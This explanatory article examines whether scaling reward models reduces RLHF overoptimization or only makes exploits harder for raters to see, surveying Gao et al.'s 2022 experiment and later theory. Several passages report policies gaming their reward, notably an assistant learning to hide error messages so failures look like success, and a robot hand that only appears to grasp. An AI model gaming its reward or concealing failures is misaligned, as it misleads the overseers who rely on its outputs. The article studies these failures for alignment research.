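# Does Scaling Reward Models Remove Overoptimization or Make It Harder to See?

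## What reward models get wrong, and what "subtler" would mean

A reward model is a neural network that scores a language model's answers in place of a human judge. Developers need one because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, and having people grade every answer during training would be far too expensive. The best-known method that uses reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became famous with ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer training process, alongside newer methods that reward a model for answers a program can check.

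A reward model's score only approximates what people want, so a language model trained hard enough against it can raise the score while its answers get worse. Larger reward models tend to predict human choices better, which should help, but it is less clear which mistakes remain. A larger reward model may make fewer mistakes of every kind, or it may mostly stop making the ones people would have noticed anyway. In the second case, the results would look better than they are.

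### From comparisons to a score

The raw material is pairs of responses. A rater reads a prompt with two responses and marks the better one. The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer engineers have swapped for one that outputs a single number, so that each response gets a score, *r*. A formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a predicted choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

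If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred by a rater. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible. Because only differences between scores matter, a score of 3 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another response to the same prompt.

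### Optimizing against the score

Developers can optimize a language model, called the policy, against a reward model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The cycle then repeats. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* responses to a prompt and the system keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the weights.

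Either way, it helps to know how far the policy has moved. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy π and its starting point π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

KL divergence is the average, over responses written by the optimized policy π, of the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each response has become than under the original policy π₀. It is measured in nats. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero, and a policy that writes only responses that have become ten times likelier has a divergence of 2.3 nats. Swapping π and π₀ changes the result, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although people often call it one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the standard training objective as the average reward minus a constant β times this divergence. The penalty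 keeps the policy's responses close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

For best-of-*n*, the KL divergence can be estimated as log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which gives 1.4 nats for ten draws and 5.9 for a thousand. Researchers long treated this formula as exact, but it is an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as one. Numerical examples in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) show that the true value can level off well below the bound. This happens because drawing more responses changes very little once the best available one is almost certain to be among them.

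Overoptimization occurs when a policy is optimized so far against a proxy reward, the reward model's score, that true quality stalls or falls while the score keeps rising. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) traced the effect across reward models of very different sizes and gives a simple example of how it can arise. If longer answers are always better among the responses in the reward model's training data, the model learns that length is good. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, past anything in the training data and past the point where length helps, and the score still rises.

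### Two gaps between the score and the truth

So far "mistake" has covered two kinds of error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three rewards: what developers truly want, what people with limited time say, and what the trained proxy outputs. Model error is the difference between the reward model's score and what its raters would say. Rater error is the difference between what the raters say and what is true or wanted.

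The distinction matters because people can deal with reward model error once they see it. If a policy produces gibberish that the reward model scores highly, a person who reads the output will reject it, which is why Wen and colleagues call such exploits less harmful. When a policy exploits rater error, the output scores highly and the reader approves it too. Gao and colleagues mention an early case in which a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to only appear to grasp a ball. They also note that their own experiment leaves out overoptimization caused by rater error.

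More capacity clearly helps with model error, but the training procedure gives no reason to expect it to help with rater error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one 70% of the time. The training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the recorded choice. It is lowest, at 0.61, when the model predicts that raters will choose the wrong answer 70% of the time. A model that favoured the right answer and predicted 30% would have a loss of 0.95. Training would push that model back towards the raters' mistake, and a larger network can match the mistake more exactly.

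More data does not fix this either. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what an AI system did. The paper proves that, in this setting, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy whose behaviour looks best to the rater. In its example, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If the rater takes the absence of error messages as a good sign, the assistant learns to hide failures.

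Both gaps appear, at least in outline, in a large study, *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). It trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, with users' votes as the labels. It then measured how strongly the choices were associated with style (length and formatting). Voters favoured longer answers, and the models favoured them even more, though this excess tended to shrink as models and data grew. Early in training, a model picked the voters' favourite 82% of the time when it was the longer answer but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one, and the second figure then rose slowly.

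The reward model's extra preference for longer answers, beyond the voters' own, is model error. Even a reward model that predicted the votes perfectly would reproduce the voters' preference. It is hard to say how much of that preference is error, because longer answers are sometimes better.

### Three things a larger reward model could do

An exploit is an output, or a feature of one, that gets reward it does not deserve. Here, an exploit is obvious if the raters would catch it and hidden if they would not. Obvious exploits therefore come from reward model error and hidden ones from rater error, more or less by definition. "Hidden" is relative to the raters, since an expert who spends hours on an output may catch an exploit that a rater misses in three minutes.

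Not every reward model error is an exploit. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) sorts reward errors into harmful, benign and beneficial ones. For instance, scoring a mediocre answer too low can steer the policy away from such answers and speed up real improvement. The number of errors a reward model makes on a fixed test set is therefore a poor measure of how many exploits appear in the trained policy's outputs.

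Suppose developers replace a small reward model with a larger one and optimize against it just as hard. Under *even reduction*, obvious and hidden exploits both become rarer. Under *uneven reduction*, obvious exploits become rarer while hidden ones stay about as common, so the exploits that remain look subtler. Under *displacement*, obvious exploits become rarer and hidden ones become more common in absolute number. The table illustrates these outcomes with invented counts per 1,000 responses.

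| | Obvious exploits | Hidden exploits | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small reward model | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| Larger one, even reduction | 50 | 10 | 17% |
| Larger one, uneven reduction | 50 | 20 | 29% |
| Larger one, displacement | 50 | 35 | 41% |

All three outcomes predict fewer obvious exploits, and there is decent evidence for this prediction. Wang and colleagues found that larger models got steadily better at rejecting answers with planted factual errors and answers that strayed from the question. This finding fits all three outcomes, so it cannot show which one is correct.

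An impression that the surviving exploits are subtler can't distinguish uneven reduction, where visible exploits fall more than hidden ones, from displacement, where hidden exploits replace visible ones. The hidden share rises in both cases, but uneven reduction does no new harm. Telling them apart requires an absolute count of hidden exploits, which in turn requires a reference that catches what the raters miss, such as experts without a time limit or an exact check of the answer.

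### A worked example

Improving a reward model could make something worse through displacement. The following example illustrates how, using simple arithmetic and made-up numbers.

Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of quality, rater error and model error, which are independent and normally distributed around zero with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The total variance is 2, so the standard deviation is 1.41. A response two standard deviations above the mean scores 2.83, a level best-of-n reaches on average with about 27 draws. Gao and colleagues derive that each part's expected share of such a score is proportional to its variance. The expected quality is therefore 1.41, with 0.71 of rater error and 0.71 of model error.

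If the reward model copied the raters perfectly, there would be no model error. The total variance would drop to 1.5, and two standard deviations would come to 2.45. Two thirds of that (1.63) would be quality and one third (0.82) would be rater error. Both are larger than before, including the error that raters cannot see, because selection pressure that had partly gone to model error now goes entirely to quality and rater error.

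By the definitions above, this is a mild case of displacement. Total error falls from 1.41 to 0.82, and rater error stays at half the size of quality throughout. If a developer used the better reward model to select a little less hard, at 1.73 standard deviations, quality would be the same as before at 1.41, rater error would be the same at 0.71, and model error would be zero, which is uneven reduction. The label therefore depends on whether one compares the two reward models at equal optimization pressure or at equal quality.

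The result also depends on its assumptions, some of which are doubtful. The first is that the distributions are normal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when errors are independent of quality and extreme values are rare enough, harder selection keeps raising quality. When the errors have heavy tails, meaning that enormous values occasionally occur, selection can end up finding almost nothing but error, leaving quality no higher than where it began. The two open reward models tested in the paper looked closer to the benign case. But quality never falls as the proxy reward rises in that case, and Gao and colleagues did see it fall, so Kwa and colleagues concluded that there must be other kinds of error. The example therefore accounts for the shortfall in quality but not for its decline.

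The independence assumption is even less secure, and Kwa and colleagues say that it seems to fail in practice. If it fails, the result can reverse. Suppose that model error exaggerates the raters' own bias, as the *WorldPM* models did with length. In the extreme case where model error doubles the rater error, the same selection gives a quality and a rater error of 1.15 each. Removing the exaggeration raises quality to 1.63 and lowers rater error to 0.82. In this example, a reward model that copies the raters more accurately reduces the hidden rater error by almost a third.

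| At two standard deviations | Quality | Rater error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Model error that doubles rater error | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Model error removed | 1.63 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Model error removed, half the variance of rater error gone | 1.79 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Both errors removed | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |

The example also assumes that the reward model inherits all of the rater error, which requires raters to err in a consistent direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain this condition in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, which proposes a hypothesis and has no data yet. If raters' lapses are independent and centred on the right answer, they average out in a large dataset. The reward model would then inherit no rater error, and the bottom row of the table would apply. Lapses do not average out if raters consistently err in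 the same direction, for example because they all work under the same strain.

A strong reward model may also fail to learn even raters' consistent mistakes. In the example, if a larger reward model removes model error, also removing about 16% of the variance of the inherited rater error is enough to keep the hidden part from growing.

Experiments with strong models trained on weaker models' labels give some reason to think this can happen. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) reports that larger students agreed less with their supervisor's errors than smaller students did, although all of them were trained to imitate the supervisor. In reward modelling, however, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. The paper also warns that systematic errors could carry over to the student if they are easy to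 learn.

Newer results also make the gains look fragile. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on labels from models with 1 to 2 billion, then tested them on preference data from other sources. One student beat its teacher by 1.5 percentage points on the dataset it had trained on, but by only 0.5 points on another. The supervisors in both studies were small models, whose errors may be easier or harder to copy than people's.

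## The 2022 experiment: reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters

Before 2022, researchers had often seen policies overoptimize a reward model, but nobody had measured the effect carefully because human labels cost too much. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI avoided that cost by running their experiment without human labelers. Their models are now small and old, so their numbers are out of date. But later studies still use the design and the equations, and the main result is still the best-known reason to think that larger reward models help.

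### A reward model in place of the raters

The gold model, whose scores the team treated as the truth, was a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. To produce 100,000 comparisons, a policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, the gold model scored both, and the team recorded the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. The team held back 10% of the comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They also trained two smaller proxies but dropped them because they barely beat chance.

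The team then optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-*n* or a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO), and scored the results with the gold model. The main policy had 1.2 billion parameters and, like the reward models, used the architecture of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The team set the starting policy's average reward at zero and measured gold reward in standard deviations.

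The gold model needs to be larger than the proxies for the comparison to resemble real life. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reused the design, explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully. In the 2022 experiment, the gold model had 2,000 times as many parameters as the smallest proxy but only twice as many as the largest.

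The paper's appendix shows the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters chose for one prompt, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", as the number of candidate answers grew.

| Answers drawn | Winning answer, shortened | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
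| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten draws, the system picks the right answer, a sponge. With a hundred, it picks a tornado, described as "a swirling cloud of swirling air". The tornado is an obvious exploit by the definition used here, because the gold model stands in for the rater and gives it a lower score. As the last rows show, gold reward on a single prompt fluctuates, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts.

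### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against *d*, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so its square root is the more natural scale. Two formulas fitted the gold reward *R*:

Best-of-*n*: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and from one reward model to another. In the best-of-*n* formula, *a* is the gold reward gained per unit of distance at the very start, and *b* sets how quickly that gain shrinks as distance grows. The reinforcement learning formula works similarly, except very close to the start, where its slope is infinite. The authors acknowledge that it probably fails there, but the versions they tried without this defect fitted or extrapolated less well.

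Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-*n*, the slope is a − 2b·d, so the peak is at d = a/2b and its height is a²/4b. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b·log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). The bracket in the formula equals *b* there, so the height is b·exp(a/b − 1).

The formulas also give the point at which further optimization has erased the entire gain in gold reward. With best-of-*n*, gold reward returns to zero at twice the peak distance, or four times the KL divergence at the peak. With reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence, so it declines more gradually after the peak.

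The rows below use invented coefficients to show how much a smaller *b* helps. In each pair, *a* is 1 and *b* drops by a fifth.

| Method | b | KL divergence at the peak | Gold reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | 0.25 | 4.0 nats | 1.00 |
| Best-of-*n* | 0.20 | 6.3 nats | 1.25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 7.4 nats | 1.36 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 20.1 nats | 1.79 |

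For best-of-*n*, the better reward model raises the peak gold reward by a quarter, but reaching that peak takes about 1,400 draws per prompt instead of about 150. At 4 nats, the improvement is smaller, from 1.00 to 1.20. At 16 nats, the gold reward has fallen back to its starting value with the first reward model but is still 0.80 with the second. As long as *b* is above zero, though, the gold reward eventually peaks and then falls. If the formulas are right, a larger reward model delays overoptimization and makes it milder but doesn't remove it.

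### How far to trust the curves

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it still fit when they later ran the experiment with up to 60,000. By the usual formula for best-of-*n*, this raised the KL divergence from about 6 nats to about 10. The choice of 60,000 was deliberate. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post from earlier in 2022, reports that reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to drop, and that best-of-*n* would need around 60,000 draws to reach the same KL divergence.

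Running best-of-60,000 repeatedly would take a huge amount of compute. The post instead describes drawing one large batch of answers, ranking them by proxy reward, and calculating how often each answer would rank first among all possible subsets of size *n*. One batch then gives an estimate for every *n* up to the batch size.

The KL values on the horizontal axis are a little uncertain. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* later showed that the formula used to calculate them is close to exact only when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the samples. An answer as short as "A sponge" could well appear many times in 60,000 samples, so the true divergence at the far end of the axis may be below 10 nats, at least for prompts with short answers. That would change the fitted coefficients somewhat, but gold reward would still fall where the plots show it falling.

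The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Gao and colleagues chose its shape after seeing all the data, then fitted the coefficients to the early part of each run and checked how well they predicted the rest. They found no good formula for the proxy reward, which grew roughly linearly with *d*, but not closely enough for a straight line to predict it well.

Theory also roughly predicts a single peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, true reward changes direction at most once as optimization against a proxy increases. The theorem allows many curves besides these two, so it supports the general shape more than the exact formulas.

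### What changed with size and with data

From 3 million to 3 billion parameters, *b* fell smoothly as the reward model grew, in both best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning. In best-of-*n*, the coefficient *a* also changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, a single value of *a* worked for every proxy, so the benefit of size appeared only in *b*.

The trends were roughly logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in parameters lowered *b* by about the same amount. Going from 3 million to 30 million parameters lowered *b* about as much as going from 300 million to 3 billion, using far less compute. But the same cut in *b* raises the peak more when *b* is already small. With *a* held at 1 in the best-of-*n* formula, lowering *b* from 0.25 to 0.20 adds 0.25 to the peak gold reward, and lowering it again to 0.15 adds 0.42.

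More preference data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that threshold all of them improved, the larger ones generally faster, but the larger models did not start improving at a much smaller number of comparisons. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" raises the possibility that this last result could be an artifact of the experimental setup, since it contradicted other results inside OpenAI.

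To check whether the small datasets gave too little training time, the team trained on the same 2,000 comparisons four times. The loss on held-out comparisons went from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693, and gold reward did not change. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and gave substantially better gold reward. The coefficients followed no simple law in the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later looked for such a law in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

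Increasing a reward model's size or its training data lowers its held-out loss, so Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with the same loss might be equally robust to optimization, whatever their size or amount of training data. If so, developers could judge a reward model's robustness without optimizing anything against it. They called their evidence for the hypothesis weak, and later work gives reasons to doubt it.

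Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They then used each one as the gold model for the other nine. A proxy's accuracy on test pairs predicted how much gold reward its policy would lose, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-*n* and 0.61 for PPO, but proxies with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. Accuracy is a cruder measure than loss because it ignores how confident the reward model was, so the results don't refute the strict form of the hypothesis, though a developer would be unwise to rely on it.

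How well a test predicts overoptimization depends partly on which solutions it compares. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, fitted the best-of-*n* formula to 14 openly available reward models choosing among solutions to mathematics problems. They measured overoptimization as the area between the proxy and true curves, using the correctness of the final answer as the true reward. One common test compares correct solutions written by people with wrong ones written by GPT-4, which are much longer. Scores on that test explained only 3% of the variation in overoptimization for one policy. When the researchers instead compared three correct solutions with three wrong ones, drawn from a variety of models, scores explained 94%. A reward model can do well on the first test by distinguishing human solutions from GPT-4's,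 but that ability is of little use when a single policy writes all the answers.

### Other ways to change the pressure

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence from the starting policy than best-of-*n* to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Best-of-*n* only picks from answers that the starting policy already writes, so its divergence grows with the logarithm of *n*. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the one before, and the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may not affect reward at all.

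When gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead, the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning starts with a wider gap between the two rewards and reaches a higher peak gold reward. So "equal optimization pressure" has a clear meaning only within one method. If one reward model is tested at 10 nats with best-of-*n* and another at 10 nats with reinforcement learning, they have not been under equal pressure.

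In this experiment, the usual KL penalty did not steer the policy away from exploits. Runs with different penalties traced the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence, so a penalty gave no benefit over stopping earlier. The penalized policies did differ from the unpenalized ones, since at a given divergence they earned more proxy reward, but no more gold reward. In an online discussion of the paper, Gao guessed that the cause might be the many extra training steps a penalized run needs to reach the same divergence. Gao and his coauthors were less sure of this result than of the others, because it seemed sensitive to the training settings.

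The experiment also included a larger policy, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, optimized against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization, as one might expect of a model with less room to improve. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly identical, so the more capable policy did not seem to exploit the proxy more. Results with the 3-billion-parameter proxy were similar.

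"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" offers a possible explanation. If this kind of training mostly reweights answers the policy would already have given, a larger policy may only be better at imitating the human demonstrations it started from, without optimizing any harder against the reward model. The paper notes that two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and later studies have covered a wider range.

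### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant split it into four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), and Gao and colleagues used these to interpret their coefficients.

The **regressional** mechanism is that selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for the noise in it. The worked example in the previous section was of this kind: gold reward rose more slowly than proxy reward but never fell. Gao and colleagues therefore linked this mechanism to *a*. Proxy reward rises roughly linearly with *d*, and how far *a* falls below that line's slope shows how much of the optimization goes into noise.

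An **extremal** failure occurs when a relationship that holds for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two versions. In one, the learned relationship was only an approximation, accurate enough for the cases observed. In the other, the relationship itself changes, as when the wind blows harder than an instrument can register. Gao and colleagues thought extremal failures were mostly responsible for *b*, and so for the fall in gold reward after the peak. If so, the decline in *b* with size means that larger reward models stay accurate further from their training data.

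Causal Goodhart can occur when a feature correlates with quality without causing it. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy can then write longer answers without adding information. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" predicts that this effect will look much like regressional Goodhart in its data, so the curves cannot distinguish between the two.

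In the **adversarial** case, the policy actively manipulates the measure. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this. They warned that a more capable system might, and that the trends could then break down, so readers should be careful about extrapolating them.

The link between *b* and extremal failure is plausible, and some later theory supports it. According to *Chasing the Tail* (2025), a proxy that misjudges the very best answers can look fine under light optimization and then collapse under heavy optimization. A proxy that ranks the top 10% of answers correctly but misgrades the rest does nearly as well as a perfect one at moderate KL divergence. A dataset of 90,000 comparisons contains very few one-in-60,000 answers, so the proxy has the least training data on the answers that heavy selection will pick.

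But gold reward can also fall for a less dramatic reason. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers a proxy whose scores for right and wrong answers both follow normal distributions. Right answers score higher on average, but scores for wrong answers are more spread out. A few draws favour right answers. With many draws, the highest score is increasingly likely to belong to some freakishly overrated wrong answer. The top scores of the two groups draw level at roughly

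n = exp( (difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²) )

With a difference in means of 1 and a difference in standard deviations of 0.3, this gives about 260 draws. If a better reward model narrowed the difference in standard deviations to 0.25, the figure would be about 3,000. The proxy behaves the same way throughout, including at the extremes. The result requires only that the size of the error depend on whether the answer is right, which violates the independence assumption in the earlier worked example. A falling *b* could therefore mean that larger reward models make fewer large errors on bad answers, without improving especially on unfamiliar ones.

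Gao and colleagues seem to have doubted the mapping themselves. The paper's 2023 conference version keeps only the regressional part. When a reader objected online that the effects should not separate so neatly, Gao replied that one subset of the regressional kind can be separated cleanly, but agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

The mapping does lead to one practical prediction, about collecting fresh labels during training. Suppose developers divide a reinforcement learning run into *k* equal stages and train a new reward model before each one. If the coefficients stay constant and the distances add up, the formula becomes

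R = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

The extra term offsets the losses associated with *b* but not those associated with *a*. It multiplies both the distance and the height of the peak by *k*. Three stages would therefore triple the best achievable gold reward, but the paper predicts that the formula will fail once the stages become too short. Even where the formula holds, the new labels come from the same rater, with the same blind spots.

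### What a synthetic rater leaves out

The gold model both supplies the labels and defines the truth, so the experiment has no rater error by construction. This is convenient, but it limits what the experiment can show about hidden exploits. Gao and colleagues call it the main limitation of their work. In their online summary, they also suggested that the mismatch between labels and human intent plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty in giving an AI system the right objective.

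The gold model detects every exploit in the experiment, so all of them are obvious. The smooth fall in *b* shows that larger reward models left fewer obvious errors to exploit. This is good evidence about model error, but because the experiment had no hidden exploits, it can't show whether they became rarer or more common.

Even for model error, the results for the largest proxies probably look too favourable. Gao and colleagues add in the 2023 version of their paper that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate is likely to grow as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. A proxy identical to the gold model, for example, would have a *b* of zero, and the experiment would register no overoptimization even if the gold model had faults of its own. The largest proxy was half the size of the gold model and had the same architecture. Some of the decline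 in *b* may therefore reflect how easily one GPT-3 model can copy another, and human judgment may be harder to copy.

The similarity between the proxy and gold models causes a second problem. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" notes that reward models tend to be correlated with one another, so results from the synthetic setting might not carry over to the real one. If both models overrate some feature of an answer, the gold reward rises along with the proxy reward, and the experiment counts the shared mistake as an improvement. The labels were also unusually clean because the gold model always picked the answer it scored higher, however small the difference, whereas people are inconsistent when answers are close and disagree with each other.

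The riddle shows an error that the experiment misses because it treats the gold model's scores as correct. The winning answer after 30,000 draws was a pothole, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the 0.48 it had given the correct answer, a sponge. A pothole is wrong because it is a single hole, not something full of holes. By the experiment's measure, though, it is the best answer in the table, and a proxy that copied the gold model perfectly would choose it over the sponge. How often this happened is unknown, because the team did little analysis of what the optimized answers said.

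## How much a larger reward model can do with limited preference data

In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes on the same 90,000 comparisons. The larger models learned more from them, but there must be a limit, since a fixed set of comparisons contains only so much information about what raters prefer. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues tried to find that limit. They proved a bound for a simplified version of the problem, then ran a variant of the 2022 experiment with newer models to see whether real reward models followed the same curve.

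### A ceiling with two parts

The simplified problem begins with a large pool of possible responses. Their gold rewards are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random share *p* of the pool relevant, and the policy must pick a relevant response. The policy may move at most *K* nats from a starting policy that ignores reward, and everything it knows about rewards comes from *M* comparisons, between pairs that the experimenter chose without knowing any rewards. The gain, meaning the average gold reward above the starting policy's, then has a ceiling:

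gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

When *pM* is large, the data term is roughly log(*pM*). Suppose a developer has 100,000 comparisons and 1% of the pool is relevant to any one prompt. The data term is then 7.6 nats. A policy that moves 4 nats can gain at most 2.8σ, and one that moves 7.6 nats can gain at most 3.9σ. Moving 20 nats does not raise that limit.

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the KL budget, it uses a standard inequality from information theory, which holds for any positive number *t*:

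t · gain ≤ K + log( average of e^(t × reward above the mean) under the starting policy )

For normally distributed rewards, the last term is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by *t* gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2, and minimizing the right-hand side over *t* gives gain ≤ σ√(2K). Doubling the gain therefore takes four times the divergence, because very good responses are rare under a normal distribution.

The bound for the data budget comes from counting responses. *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* different responses, of which about 2*pM* are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about other responses, so picking one of those brings only an average reward. Even if the comparisons revealed exact rewards, the policy could at best choose the highest-reward response among the 2*pM*, and the best of *m* independent normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. The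 extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average response.

The number of parameters in the reward model does not appear in the bound, because the proof lets the policy use the comparisons directly, and a reward model of any size is one way of processing them.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the ceiling. They take about √(2M) responses, compare every pair, and score each response by its share of wins. As *K* and the data grow, the gain approaches the same formula with log(p√(2M)) as the data term. Taking the square root of a number halves its logarithm, so for a fixed *p* the gain is eventually within a factor of about 1.4 of the ceiling. The method also works with noisy labels, because a response's mistaken wins and losses average out over many comparisons.

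### How far to optimize

The bound suggests making *K* about as large as log(*pM*). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one lets the policy move further without raising the maximum possible gain. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify 2.3 more nats. In best-of-*n*, where the divergence is roughly log *n* − 1, this is about ten times as many draws, or only about three times as many if the true limit is closer to what the construction achieves.

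This explains why the gold reward stops rising, but not why it falls. The ideal reward model in the proof gives each response its expected reward given the comparisons. Responses that nobody compared get an average score, so on average the proxy reward equals the gold reward, and both level off together. Ordinary reward model training does not guarantee that the two will match. If a reward model overrates some unfamiliar responses, further optimization will move the policy toward them.

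Other theoretical work does predict the fall, by starting from the reward model's error instead of its training data. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-*n* with a good alternative policy. One part of best-of-*n*'s shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The other part grows with ε√n, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary responses. The best *n* therefore grows roughly as ε^(−2/3), and the paper constructs cases in which quality declines beyond it. Halving the error raises the best *n* by a factor of about 1.6, or less than half a nat.

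Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure error by how often the reward model misranks a pair of responses, and success by win rate against the starting policy. In their bound, the damage from exploiting the reward model grows roughly as the number of draws, *n*, times that error rate. Halving the error rate therefore allows about twice as many draws for the same damage, which adds 0.7 nats. Both results are worst-case guarantees, so a real reward model may do better, but they suggest that a larger reward model would have to be much more accurate before a developer could safely optimize much harder against it.

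Sriraman and Block also propose a way to stay within a KL budget. The system draws many responses and returns one at random from, say, the highest-scoring 1%. With enough draws, the divergence stays near log 100, or 4.6 nats, and drawing more does not weaken the performance guarantee. The developer still has to choose the percentage, and the right choice depends on how good the reward model is.

### The test with newer models

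Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model. The proxies came from a different model family and had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The gold model was more than 17 times the size of the largest proxy, compared with twice in 2022, so a proxy was less likely to look good merely by copying the gold model.

The training data came from 1,000 prompts that people had sent to chatbots on a public comparison site. A policy with 4 billion parameters wrote 600 responses to each prompt, which the researchers split into 300 pairs. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. In the clean version, the label always went to the response with the higher gold reward. In the noisy version, the researchers drew labels at random using the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of them.

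They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. They tried best-of-*n* for *n* up to 8,192, a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and recorded the highest average gold reward across all *n*. They also tried exponential tilting, which gives each of the 8,192 responses a weight that grows exponentially with its proxy reward. In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty converges to the same weighting.

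Both methods only reweight responses that the starting policy has already written. A policy trained by reinforcement learning can learn to write responses that would never appear in 8,192 draws, and the experiment does not test whether the law holds for such a policy. Because the experiment records only the peak, the fits describe the best result available to someone who can see the gold reward and do not measure how far quality falls if a developer optimizes past the peak.

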